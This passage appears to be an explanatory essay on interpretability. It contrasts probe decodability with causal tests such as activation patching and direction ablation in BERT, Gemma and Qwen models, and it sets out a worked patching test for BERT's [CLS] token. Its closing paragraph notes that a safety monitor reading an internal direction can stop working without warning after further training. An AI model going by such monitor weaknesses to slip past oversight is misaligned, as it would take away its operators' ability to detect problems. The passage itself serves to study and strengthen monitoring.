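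Good performance on new examples doesn't rule out this problem. In a small transformer trained on an artificial sequence task, the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the penalised probe's error on held-out data, but changing the model's activations along the unpenalised probe's directions barely affected the output. The theory doesn't cover logistic regression, which Marion and colleagues used. Their probes probably also had a penalty, but nobody chose its size by testing interventions.

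Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme gap in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*. They computed the difference between the average vectors for text and for images in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model trained on both. Removing the direction of this difference at layer 8 cut accuracy on a text-only task about coloured objects from 82% to about 7%, while accuracy on a logic task rose by two points.

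Another test measured how well single directions at layer 8 could tell navigation prompts from prompts with true-or-false expressions. A probe on the whole vector classified every prompt correctly. Random directions averaged 82.5% accuracy because the two kinds of prompt use such different words. The direction with the large effect scored only 54.0%, little better than chance.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the probes and the intervention involved different tasks. Removing the direction had almost no effect on navigation in this model. The result shows decoding accuracy can be a poor guide to where an important direction lies. Sadeghi and Becker provide better evidence about a single property because they tested reading and steering on the same concepts.

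Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that predicts whether Gemma-2-9B will treat a statement as true. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a vector into many features. Of the 16 features that best matched the probe's direction, only two were among the 16 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both measures flipped 13% of the model's true-or-false answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for 16 random features.

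### What a probe alone can establish

Even perfect probe accuracy wouldn't show that the model uses the concept. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model that uses a concept and a model that doesn't can have the same separating hyperplane. If the layers after the probed one were replaced with layers that ignore the probe's direction, the probed vectors would stay the same, and so would the probe's score. Control tasks and comparisons with untrained models can't detect the difference either, because they also depend only on the vectors up to that layer.

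According to Joshi and colleagues, a sentiment probe that is 92% accurate at layer 12 supports the claim that sentiment is linearly decodable there, but not that the layer computes sentiment or that the model relies on it. They annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence.

In their own paper, for example, they write that removing part-of-speech information barely affected BERT's word predictions. But Elazar and colleagues reported large drops when they removed part-of-speech information, and no effect when they removed information about phrase boundaries.

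Patching can show that changing a vector is enough to change the output on the inputs tested, but changing other vectors may have the same effect.

### A test for BERT's [CLS] token

Frozen BERT doesn't output a sentiment label, so a researcher first has to choose an output that could depend on sentiment. The obvious choice is its prediction for a masked word. For example, we could add a sentence to one of the templates: "The city is dirty. My brown dog is very nice. I [MASK] my dog." Let D be the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "love" to the probability of "hate" at the masked position.

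The first step is to replace "nice" with "dirty" and check that D falls. If it doesn't, BERT's choice between these words doesn't depend on the adjective, and the researcher needs a different behaviour. If it does, the next step is to run the "dirty" sentence with the [CLS] vector from the "nice" sentence at one layer, and calculate

effect = (D patched − D dirty) / (D nice − D dirty).

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it had the same effect as changing the word. We can check the code against three values we know in advance. Patching [CLS] at layer 0 must give 0, because the vector is the same for every input. Patching it after layer 12 must also give 0, because word prediction doesn't use that vector. Patching the adjective's vector at layer 0 must give 1, because this is the same as changing the word.

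Therefore, only layers 1 to 11 can provide evidence that BERT uses [CLS] here. The masked position can attend directly to the adjective, so it can get the sentiment without [CLS]. The effect could well be close to zero at every layer, even though a probe separates the training sentences perfectly from layer 1 onwards.

If patching does have an effect, the researcher can test the probe's direction by transferring only that component. With h for the target's [CLS] vector, h′ for the source's and w for the probe's weights, the patched vector is

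h + [(w·h′ − w·h) / (w·w)] w.

It would be useful to compare w with random directions and with the difference between the class averages. If the difference between the averages changes the word and w doesn't, BERT uses sentiment in [CLS] but the probe has found the wrong direction. The researcher should first refit the probe, because the extra sentence changes the [CLS] vectors, and then run the test on adjectives that the probe was not trained on.

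Next-sentence prediction would be a better behaviour for testing the last layer, because its answer comes from the final [CLS] vector. The first passage could describe the dog and the second could be "I love my dog." Patching the whole vector after layer 12 would always have an effect of 1, so only testing a single direction would be informative.

### When decodability is enough

Someone who wants to sort reviews or filter requests needs only a classifier that works on new examples. The probe on CLIP's [CLS] vector, for instance, classified photographs better than the classifier that ignored [CLS]. In Joshi and colleagues' scheme, two-class classification requires only that the representation preserve linear separability, while steering and editing a model's knowledge require more.

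Probes may also be easier to reuse in other models than steering directions are. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit linear maps between the vectors of their three models, then used these maps to transfer both probes and steering directions. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. The transferred steering directions kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases.

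Evidence that the model uses the direction a safety monitor reads could still make the monitor more trustworthy. If the model doesn't rely on that direction, further training could change it without visibly changing the model's behaviour. The monitor would then stop working without warning, so its operators should test it again whenever the model changes.
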